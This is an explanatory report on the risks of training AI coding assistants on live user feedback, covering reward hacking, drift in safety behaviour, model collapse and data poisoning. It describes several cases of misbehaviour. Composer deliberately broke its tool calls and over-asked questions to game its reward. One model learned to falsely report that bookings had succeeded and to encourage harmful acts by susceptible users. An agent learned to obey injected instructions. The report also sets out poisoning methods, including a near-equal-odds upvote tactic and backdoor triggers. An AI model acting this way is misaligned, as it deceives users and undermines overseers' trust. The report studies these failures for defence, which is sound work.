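Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases in which Composer raised its reward without doing better work. In one, Cursor's data selection step originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a structured request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not produce a negative reward.

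In the policy gradient formula, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then has an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so making a broken call that removes the example from training raises the average reward by 0.4, to zero. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

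The same could happen with many of the filters from the previous section. If the model's output can cause a filter to drop a conversation, that filter is part of the reward, even if the engineers thought of it as routine cleaning. A safer design would record why each example was dropped and check whether a new checkpoint triggers the filter more often on difficult tasks.

The other hack came from the reward function. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Users sometimes need such questions, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function, though it doesn't explain how.

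Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. That works for code completion, where the programmer carries on typing, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug needs it to act. A flat penalty for questions would create the opposite problem, making the agent edit when it should ask. Cursor's tests for Composer 2 cover both problems, with ambiguous requests and questions that call for no edit.

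### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users need working code, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Training on real work removes some hacks that depend on the task being artificial. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. That defeats the purpose of an exercise, but a programmer who had lost the code might welcome it.

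However, the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of Cursor's cases it did not. Users could see that a tool call had failed, but the pipeline discarded the example. When Composer asked a question instead of making an edit, users had no bad edit to reject.

For a fault to lower the reward, users also have to notice it before the pipeline calculates the reward. They will notice within minutes if code doesn't run. They may take months to notice a database query that slows down only with a million customers, and they may never notice a security hole. Until they do, the edit persists and nobody complains, so training treats it as a success. The insecure version may even score higher than the secure one if the secure one takes longer to write or causes an error message along the way.

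Longer tasks will change this balance. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on agents only every few hours or less often, and to judge a finished result rather than a single edit. Such feedback should be more accurate, but it arrives more slowly, and one score for hundreds of thousands of tokens barely indicates which decision was wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor partly addresses this by inserting a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model made a mistake. It then trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it. This works only for mistakes that a person or program has already found.

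### When users reward the wrong behaviour

Some users will also approve of behaviour that harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version, labelled the especially good and bad ones to mimic a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained the model on them.

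In one setting, a simulated user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might not find out until they reached the airport, long after giving positive feedback.

In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This split earns the most reward, because encouragement raises the score with the 2% and lowers it with the rest. The model recognised susceptible users from background details in the conversation, and it still singled them out when those details didn't describe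 them as gullible.

Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are affected, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing no affected ones (0.98¹⁰⁰). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect it. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder for a filter to recognise as harmful.

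These experiments used small, now old models and no real people. Williams and colleagues also describe one of their settings, in which users enjoy the results of bad advice within the same conversation, as unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit a susceptible minority through ordinary training on feedback, but not how often this happens in products. In a coding assistant, the nearest equivalent might be beginners who accept code without reading it. A model could probably recognise them from their questions, although this is conjecture.

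In later work at Meta, Han and colleagues did use reactions from real users, but they trained on a batch of past reactions rather than continuously. They built a second model to predict which responses would receive a heart, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. The table compares the versions they tested.

| Result | Hearts not rewarded | Weight of 0.1 on hearts | Weight of 0.3 on hearts |
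|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot trained most strongly on hearts began to say goodbye too early, sometimes in every turn. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

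This is fairly strong evidence against relying on users to expose reward hacking, because the version with the most obvious hack also received the most approval in a live test. The problem was that hearts measured only part of what makes a response good. The predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. It doesn't seem to have failed at predicting hearts, since across ten earlier versions of the chatbot its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. Han and colleagues limited the damage by keeping the weight on hearts low and relying on the separate safety reward.

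They found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In these settings, a user's approval may be a poor guide to their interests. However, average results by type of conversation can't show whether a model treats susceptible individuals differently. OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o (see the section on testing) is another case involving real users.

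### Newer uses of production data

For Copilot's next-edit suggestions, GitHub designed an automatic grader to provide the reward instead of using customers' reactions. The grader judges the model's output on unlabelled code. It can give the same suggestion the same score every time, whereas users' reactions can be affected by distraction or haste. However, any error in the grader's design applies to every example, and the reward includes no user reactions to correct it.

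Cursor also seems to use production data to train its larger models, but more slowly. It developed Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers work with code, tools and agents. The reinforcement learning took place in constructed environments, and the announcement doesn't mention updates every few hours. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Cursor engineer, describes a similar division. An outer loop collects ratings, implicit signals and A/B results from users, while an inner loop creates harder tasks and tests. Cursor expects the biggest gains in speed from the inner loop. SpaceX has since rebranded Cursor as Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames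 Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

Grok 4.5 also shows how training data can compromise the testing step. Its training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor says the size of the advantage is unclear. It left the benchmark out of its published comparison and removed the snapshot from the training data for future models.

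## Drift caused by ordinary updates

Drift is an unintended change in behaviour that builds up over successive updates, and it can happen even if every user is honest. It has no single cause, unlike Composer's reward hacks, each of which Cursor could trace to a fault in how it scored or selected data. New training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and the model can also change the data that its successors learn from.

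### How new training overwrites old behaviour

A neural network that learns a new task often becomes sharply worse at earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It happens because different tasks share the same weights, while training measures errors only on the new examples. For instance, if training on Python examples makes a model more willing to write malware, the errors measured during training won't show it.

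Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a simple approximation for this kind of interference. Let *L* be the loss, or error, on some old behaviour, and let *g* be its gradient, ∇*L*. If an update changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

change in *L* ≈ *g* · Δθ.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its safety loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of its coding loss is (−0.6, 0.8). To reduce the coding loss, training moves the weights a small step against the coding gradient, say by (0.06, −0.08). The coding loss falls by 0.1, but the safety loss rises by 0.06. The safety loss would stay unchanged only if the update were at right angles to the safety gradient.

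Chen and colleagues sort the usual remedies into three groups. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Architectural methods freeze the old weights and train additional ones, which can slow the model's responses slightly. Rehearsal is the most direct, but it is hard to combine with the retention limits described earlier, since a developer who deletes conversations after 30 days can't rehearse older ones. Developers can still rehearse refusals, because they can write those examples themselves.

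### Why safety behaviour is easy to lose

Training on harmless data can make a model much less safe. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained the small chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding data in turn, using 5,000 examples for each subject. Its safety score, which combines truthfulness, lack of bias and refusal of harmful requests, fell from 91.4 to 43.6.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a response, so the model learns to begin with a refusal but otherwise changes little. Another theory is that pre-training, which uses far more data than safety training, leaves the model prone to revert to its earlier behaviour.

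If safety behaviour had its own set of weights, developers could freeze them and train the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. Further training on harmful examples had an unusually strong effect along these directions, but so did training on mathematics problems. Any change along these directions seemed to have a large effect on behaviour.

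Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay along these directions. The models became less harmful, but they also lost much of what they had learned about mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast and did less damage to the models' mathematical ability.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different safety examples push a model's weights in almost the same few directions, so a single example of a refusal gives nearly the same update as a whole batch. This is compatible with the previous point, because the few directions that account for most safety training can still matter for other tasks. The result is encouraging for repairing a model after the damage, but it is weaker evidence about whether developers can protect safety without giving anything up.

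### When approval teaches the wrong rule

An update can also make a model less safe by teaching it a rule that is too broad. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with OpenClaw, an agent that reads files, sends messages and acts for its user. The paper tested the agent's resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in content the agent will read.

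In the first phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and complete the task described in it. When the agent did so, the user thanked it, and the agent learned from the exchange. In the second phase, the user asked only for a report or summary of new content, but an outsider had inserted a similar task into that content. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the inserted task, such as creating a file or adding someone to a chat channel.

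Wang and colleagues tested two ways of learning. One used reinforcement learning to train an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The other changed no weights and had a second language model write reusable instructions, called skills, for later conversations. The table shows how often the hidden instructions succeeded before and after learning, averaged over five tasks.

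| Model | Reinforcement learning | Written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2% → 18.5% | 1.3% → 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% → 46.5% | 4.7% → 53.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | 11.0% → 38.5% |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0% → 6.0% | 2.2% → 16.2% |

The written skills came from only 12 conversations per task. Results varied widely around the averages. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate in only 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the rise could be abrupt. In one case, the rate went from 27.5% to 75% in eight training updates.

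The likely cause is that approval rewarded the action without showing that it was acceptable because the user had requested it. One of the written skills had the agent carry out each instruction embedded in a file without checking whether the user had asked for this. Control experiments with Qwen3.8-27B and written skills support this explanation. Praise for completing embedded tasks raised the attack success rate from 0% to 35.8%. Adding an equal number of ordinary reading requests, with no embedded task, left it at 35.0%. When the added files contained a task and the user praised the agent for not carrying it out, the rate fell to 5.8%.

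A standard defence was less successful. Wang and colleagues put markers around outside content and told the agent to act on instructions there only with the user's authorisation. This cut the attack success rate from 95% to 37.5% in the agent that had learned the bad habit through reinforcement learning, and from 97.5% to 47.5% in the one that had learned it through written skills. Both agents had resisted every attack in this test before learning the habit.

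The experiments used short training runs and simulated users, so they don't show how fast an agent would change over months of real use. But the requests were ordinary. Programmers often ask a coding assistant to do whatever a bug report says, and are pleased when it does. If the assistant learns to obey any instruction it reads, it may later obey one in the documentation of a malicious software package, so an attacker could exploit the assistant without influencing its training data.

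The same experiments show why a product's main success measure can miss the problem. In one task, GPT-OSS-20B had to send a colleague a summary of an email. Learning raised its success rate from 44.2% to 97.5%, but also raised the share of conversations in which it followed the hidden instruction from zero to 62.5%.

### Limiting the loss

Leaving out the most harmful training examples can reduce this kind of damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example changes the model's weights. Examples with large gradients damaged safety most. Many of them had very short answers where the model would normally have written longer ones.

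Their method keeps the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it by training each of three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four training stages.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
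|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Scores on the new tasks were about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning for Llama and slightly higher for both Qwen models, but the method needs 51% more computation. It could also discard some of the most useful feedback in production data, which these benchmarks wouldn't reveal. When a programmer corrects a serious mistake, the correction may well produce a large gradient, because the model gave it a low probability, and the method might then filter it out.

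Guo and colleagues instead keep the examples and change the update. In the two-weight example above, their approach, projection, would remove the part of the coding update that lies along the safety gradient, changing the update from (0.06, −0.08) to (0, −0.08). The safety loss would stay the same, to a first approximation, and the coding loss would fall by 0.064 instead of 0.1.

In a real model, SafeAnchor estimates the safety-relevant directions from 500 examples and recalculates them after training on each subject. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety-related prompts. If the refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original model's, SafeAnchor runs a short round of extra safety training.

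With this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.2 on safety after the three rounds of training, compared with 43.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing 10% safety examples into the training data, a much simpler form of rehearsal, gave 64.8. The average score on medical, legal and coding tasks was 61.4 with the method and 62.7 without protection. Each training step took about 18% longer, and finding the safety directions added around 12 minutes per subject.

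These results are hard to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that removing such directions gives no special protection. The two methods find the directions differently, and SafeAnchor has other safeguards besides projection, so its success doesn't show that safety has separate weights. The test may also slightly overstate how well SafeAnchor works, because the prompts that trigger extra safety training come from HarmBench, which also contributes to the final safety score.

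SafeAnchor's refusal test compares the updated model with the original model, which is important when updates are frequent. If a developer instead compared each checkpoint only with the previous one and allowed a 5% drop, a model that lost 1% per update would pass every test. After 100 updates, it would have only 37% of its original refusal rate (0.99¹⁰⁰). At one update every five hours, that would take about three weeks.

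Both methods have also been tested over only a few successive rounds of training, three by Guo and colleagues and four by Bach and colleagues. The coding assistant would exceed four updates within a day. Its individual updates would probably be much smaller, but neither experiment shows how the losses add up over hundreds of them.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

A deployed model also affects the world that its training data comes from, which is a separate problem from overwriting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the customer a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains on the outcome, the data will seem to confirm its prediction.

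In their mathematical model, θₜ stands for the parameters deployed in round *t*, and *D*(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying them. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example *Z*. Retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ).

In words, the next model is the one that would have done best on the data produced under the current model. Whether this process settles down depends on three numbers:

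- ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε.
- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply on either side of the best model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged, by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. Otherwise, it can fail to converge.

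The paper illustrates the limit with an equation that also fits an invented example about coding style. Let θ be the number of comments the assistant writes per function. Without the assistant, programmers would write one comment per function, but they pick up its habits, so their code averages 1 + εθ. Each new model learns to match that average. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if ε is below 1.

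| Round | Comments when ε = 0.5 | Comments when ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| Eventually | 2 | Grows without limit |

The second case could not last in practice, because programmers would delete the comments. The first case is more realistic and in some ways more worrying. The assistant settles at two comments per function and predicts its users' code perfectly, so its loss is zero. Yet the code has twice as many comments as the programmers would have written without the assistant. Perhaps they like the extra comments, but the loss is zero whether they welcome the change or have merely got used to it.

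The theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because large neural networks don't have the simple bowl-shaped loss that it requires. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer deploys it. But programmers' habits take months to change, so after a five-hour update their code still reflects the influence of many earlier checkpoints.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a guarantee that places no restriction on how the data change in response to the models. It applies to a mixture of models, from which the system draws one at random before making predictions. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. The guarantee still covers only accuracy on data that the models have influenced,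 so it has the same limitation as in the comments example.

### Learning from the model's own output

The effect is stronger if the training data include text or code that the model wrote itself. Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality and variety when successive models learn from one another's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues began the systematic study of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises their account of two phases. Small errors first accumulate and the model moves away from the real distribution, and later rare cases disappear for good.

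Rare cases disappear partly by chance. Suppose one function in a thousand uses an unusual but correct way of handling an error. A sample of 1,000 functions has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it. If the sample contains none, a simple model that copies the sample's frequencies will never produce that method, so the next model can't learn it from the first one's output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse depends on throwing away the original data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, with each model generating stories for the next. Test error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones, including the original set.

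They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. The table shows the approximate error after 100 rounds if the error after the first round is 1.

| What happens to the data | How the error grows | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data replace the old | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| Synthetic data replace the old, but the dataset grows each round | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | 5.2 |
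| Synthetic data join all earlier data | At most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | 1.6 |

The last sum never exceeds 1.65, no matter how many rounds follow. The middle row shows that a larger dataset helps, but the error still grows without limit if the developer discards the real data.

Keeping the real data doesn't prevent all the damage. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses stopped appearing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also warns that adding a small, fixed share of real data to each round may not be enough.

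Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) describes a stricter view, in which a model has suffered critical degradation if training on synthetic data makes it worse than training on real data would have. Developers should probably care about both definitions, since a model can stop getting worse and still have lost something its users need.

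Production data are partly real and partly synthetic. The assistant wrote much of the code in its logs, but the requests are new, programmers have rejected some of the bad edits, and others have failed to compile. This selection should slow collapse, but it also pushes the model towards whatever the selection favours. Training on accepted edits therefore works much like rewarding acceptance and has the problems described in the previous section.

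Frequent updates make it harder to follow Gerstgrasser and colleagues' advice, because older data are off-policy and the developer may have promised to delete them. Frequent updates also usually continue from the latest weights, since starting again from an earlier model takes longer. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes this from restarting each round from the same base model, in which case only the data can drift. When each round continues from the last, changes in the weights build up too, and training gradually removes less likely phrases. A developer could combine the approaches by updating every few hours but returning to an older base model every few months. This would remove the drift in the weights, but not in any logs reused for training.

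### Habits that spread

A reward given in one setting can also change behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in unusual detail. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Nerdy, one of several personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

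OpenAI had used a reward signal to make the Nerdy personality playful. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the habit of mentioning these creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because some of the model's answers became examples for further fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

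OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. OpenAI designed the reward itself, but a reward computed from users' reactions could spread a habit in the same way. Production data also helped OpenAI find the cause, because the mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy conversations.

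The same kind of spread is more serious when the habit is cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that when models learned to reward hack during training, their scores on tests for wider misbehaviour also rose, while models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. A hack like Composer's deliberately broken tool calls might therefore make the model less trustworthy in general, as well as wasting users' time. If so, correcting the reward would remove the incentive to hack but might leave the other changes in place.

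Inoculation prompting, which adds text to the training prompts that presents the hack as acceptable, worked well in these experiments. The models still learned to hack, but their scores for wider misbehaviour were close to those of models that never had. A plausible reason is that cheating with permission teaches a model less about breaking rules. A related method, training on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, changed the model's stated beliefs, even under hostile questioning, but didn't stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

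Inoculation prompting is harder to use with live data than in a simulation, where the developer writes the prompt and no customer sees the result. Telling a deployed assistant that cheating is acceptable would encourage it to cheat on real work. The developer could instead add that text to the logs just before training, but the data would no longer be fully on-policy because the model produced its responses without the text.

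## Poisoning through user feedback

Drift is unintentional, but an attacker can also push the model in a chosen direction. Data poisoning means placing examples or feedback in training data to change a model's behaviour. An attacker might want the coding assistant to recommend a malicious package, or to leave out a security check when it writes code for a particular bank's systems.

### What an ordinary user controls

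Each record in a feedback log contains a prompt *x*, the model's response *y* and the user's rating *f*. Someone who can write to the training set, such as an intruder in the data-engineering area, can choose all three, but an ordinary user chooses only *x* and *f* because the model generates *y*. To get a false statement into training with a positive rating, the user must first get the model to produce it.

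Partly for this reason, developers have widely regarded training on user feedback as low-risk, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025). They also expect honest ratings to outweigh dishonest ones, and feedback to change a model's tone more than its knowledge. Hillel and colleagues tested these assumptions with upvotes and downvotes.

A coding assistant gives an attacker somewhat more control than a chatbot does. The model's input includes files from the user's project, which the attacker can write. If the reward depends on whether an edit persists, the attacker can get bad edits rewarded by keeping them in a project that nobody uses.

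### The LLM Hypnosis experiments

Hillel and colleagues worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users.

They used two training methods. Both depend on how much more likely a response has become since training began:

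*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)].

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before training. If training has made a response twice as likely, *r* is log 2, or about 0.69.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) learns from single ratings, with *f* = 1 for an upvote and *f* = −1 for a downvote. It minimises

E[1 − σ(*f*β(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*))].

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point, and *z* measures how far the model has moved from that point. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted responses more likely and downvoted responses less likely.

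DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs in which a user preferred one response, *y*₊, to another, *y*₋. It minimises

−E[log σ(β(*r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋)))],

which widens the gap between the two.

To find the most false information an attacker could plant through KTO, Hillel and colleagues first let the attacker write the responses. After being taught about an invented animal, the model chose the false description in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

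In the next experiment, the attacker could use only prompts and ratings. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer when 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned.

| What the attacker tried to plant | Multiple-choice tests | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, up to 65% after | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | Little or no effect |
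| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The 65% figure comes from prompts that included the question the attacker wanted to affect. Without that question, the rate was 51%. General test scores again stayed about the same, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the attack.

The multiple-choice figures in the first two rows overstate the danger, since users rarely ask an assistant to choose between a true statement and a false one. On open questions about the animal and the news, the model went back to its original answers even with 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time.

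The result for code is more worrying because it held when the model wrote code freely. The insecure code turned off the check that a server is the one the program meant to contact. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, coding assistants are a good target, since they were trained on a lot of insecure code.

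DPO proved harder to poison. Hillel and colleagues call its results comparable to KTO's, but they report the planted claim in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar result with DPO when 10% of preference pairs were poisoned to make the model express negative views about AI whenever a prompt touched on the subject. The trained models preferred the attacker's responses, but that preference carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts.

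### Why near-equal odds help the attacker

An attacker's attempts to upvote an answer have the most effect on average when the model is equally likely to give that answer or an ordinary one. Suppose the model gives the attacker's answer with probability *p* and an ordinary answer otherwise. As in the earlier example with two suggestions, the model has a single weight, the log-odds of the attacker's answer. An upvote for that answer increases the weight by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. The attacker can upvote the answer only when it appears, so the average increase per attempt is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* = 1/2.

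| Probability of the attacker's answer | Push from one upvote | Average push per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Upvoting has little effect on average when the model gives the attacker's preferred answer 1% of the time, because the attacker almost never sees it, or 99% of the time, because the model has almost nothing left to learn. The attacker therefore looks for a prompt that makes the two answers about equally likely, which makes the average push about 25 times as large. Someone who could write the response directly would get a push of 0.99 every time, even if the model gave that answer only 1% of the time.

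Hillel and colleagues explain the attack slightly differently, saying that it selects prompts for which *r* is near zero. However, *r* is zero for every response when training starts, because π and π₀ are then the same model. A prompt's usefulness seems to depend on the probability *p* instead.

Reaching near-equal odds is not difficult with a model that follows instructions well. With suitable prompts, Qwen gave the attacker's answer 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%. GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave it 43% of the time, although Hillel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 on the results. It is harder for the attacker to affect other users, because the upvote applies to an odd prompt and what the model learns from it has to carry over to the normal questions that other people ask.

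### How many examples an attacker needs

Having millions of users may not protect a product from poisoning, even if an attacker's ratings are a tiny share of the total. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples can matter much more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

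The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

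Hillel and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they planted false financial news, 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time after they added 10,000 clean examples. Attracting more honest users may therefore protect a product less than its developer expects. Excluding business accounts raises an attacker's share of the remaining data, as calculated earlier, but this also matters less because the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

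But it doesn't follow that 250 upvotes can corrupt any model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker wrote every poisoned document, and each averaged 1,680 tokens. Their trigger also almost never appears in clean data, so no clean example taught the model to respond differently to it. If an attacker tries to change how an assistant writes a common database query, thousands of honest programmers will be rating the same kind of query. LLM Hypnosis didn't test competition from honest ratings like these, because UltraFeedback probably has almost nothing about the paper's invented animal. Rare subjects, such as an obscure software library, are likely to be much easier targets.

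Later training can also weaken an attack. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors slowly faded with continued training on clean data, but they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that companies give a model before release. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on small models whose pre-training data included comments planted in public discussions. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Another follow-up, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), found that sensitivity to poisoning depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed. A near-constant number of poisoned examples is therefore only a rule of thumb, though a better one than a percentage. When a model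 is updated continuously, an attacker can also send more poisoned data as the effect of earlier data fades.

### Tay and Gmail

Attackers were manipulating systems that learn from users long before anyone fine-tuned chatbots on ratings. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and soon withdrew it after it posted racist and antisemitic messages. According to the AI Incident Database, users of the message board 4chan had organised to flood Tay with abuse.

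Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because Tay had a function that repeated whatever a user told it to. But Tay also made offensive remarks that users hadn't told it to repeat. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler". MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) explains that Microsoft designed Tay to incorporate text from its conversations into its responses, but expresses doubt that this counts as learning.

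Microsoft used the word itself in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), but declined to tell NPR how the algorithm worked (Northeast Indiana Public Radio, 2016). It is therefore unclear whether users' messages changed any weights or were only added to a store of phrases. Either way, Tay drew on what users wrote, not on ratings of its answers, so attackers could supply the offensive text directly.

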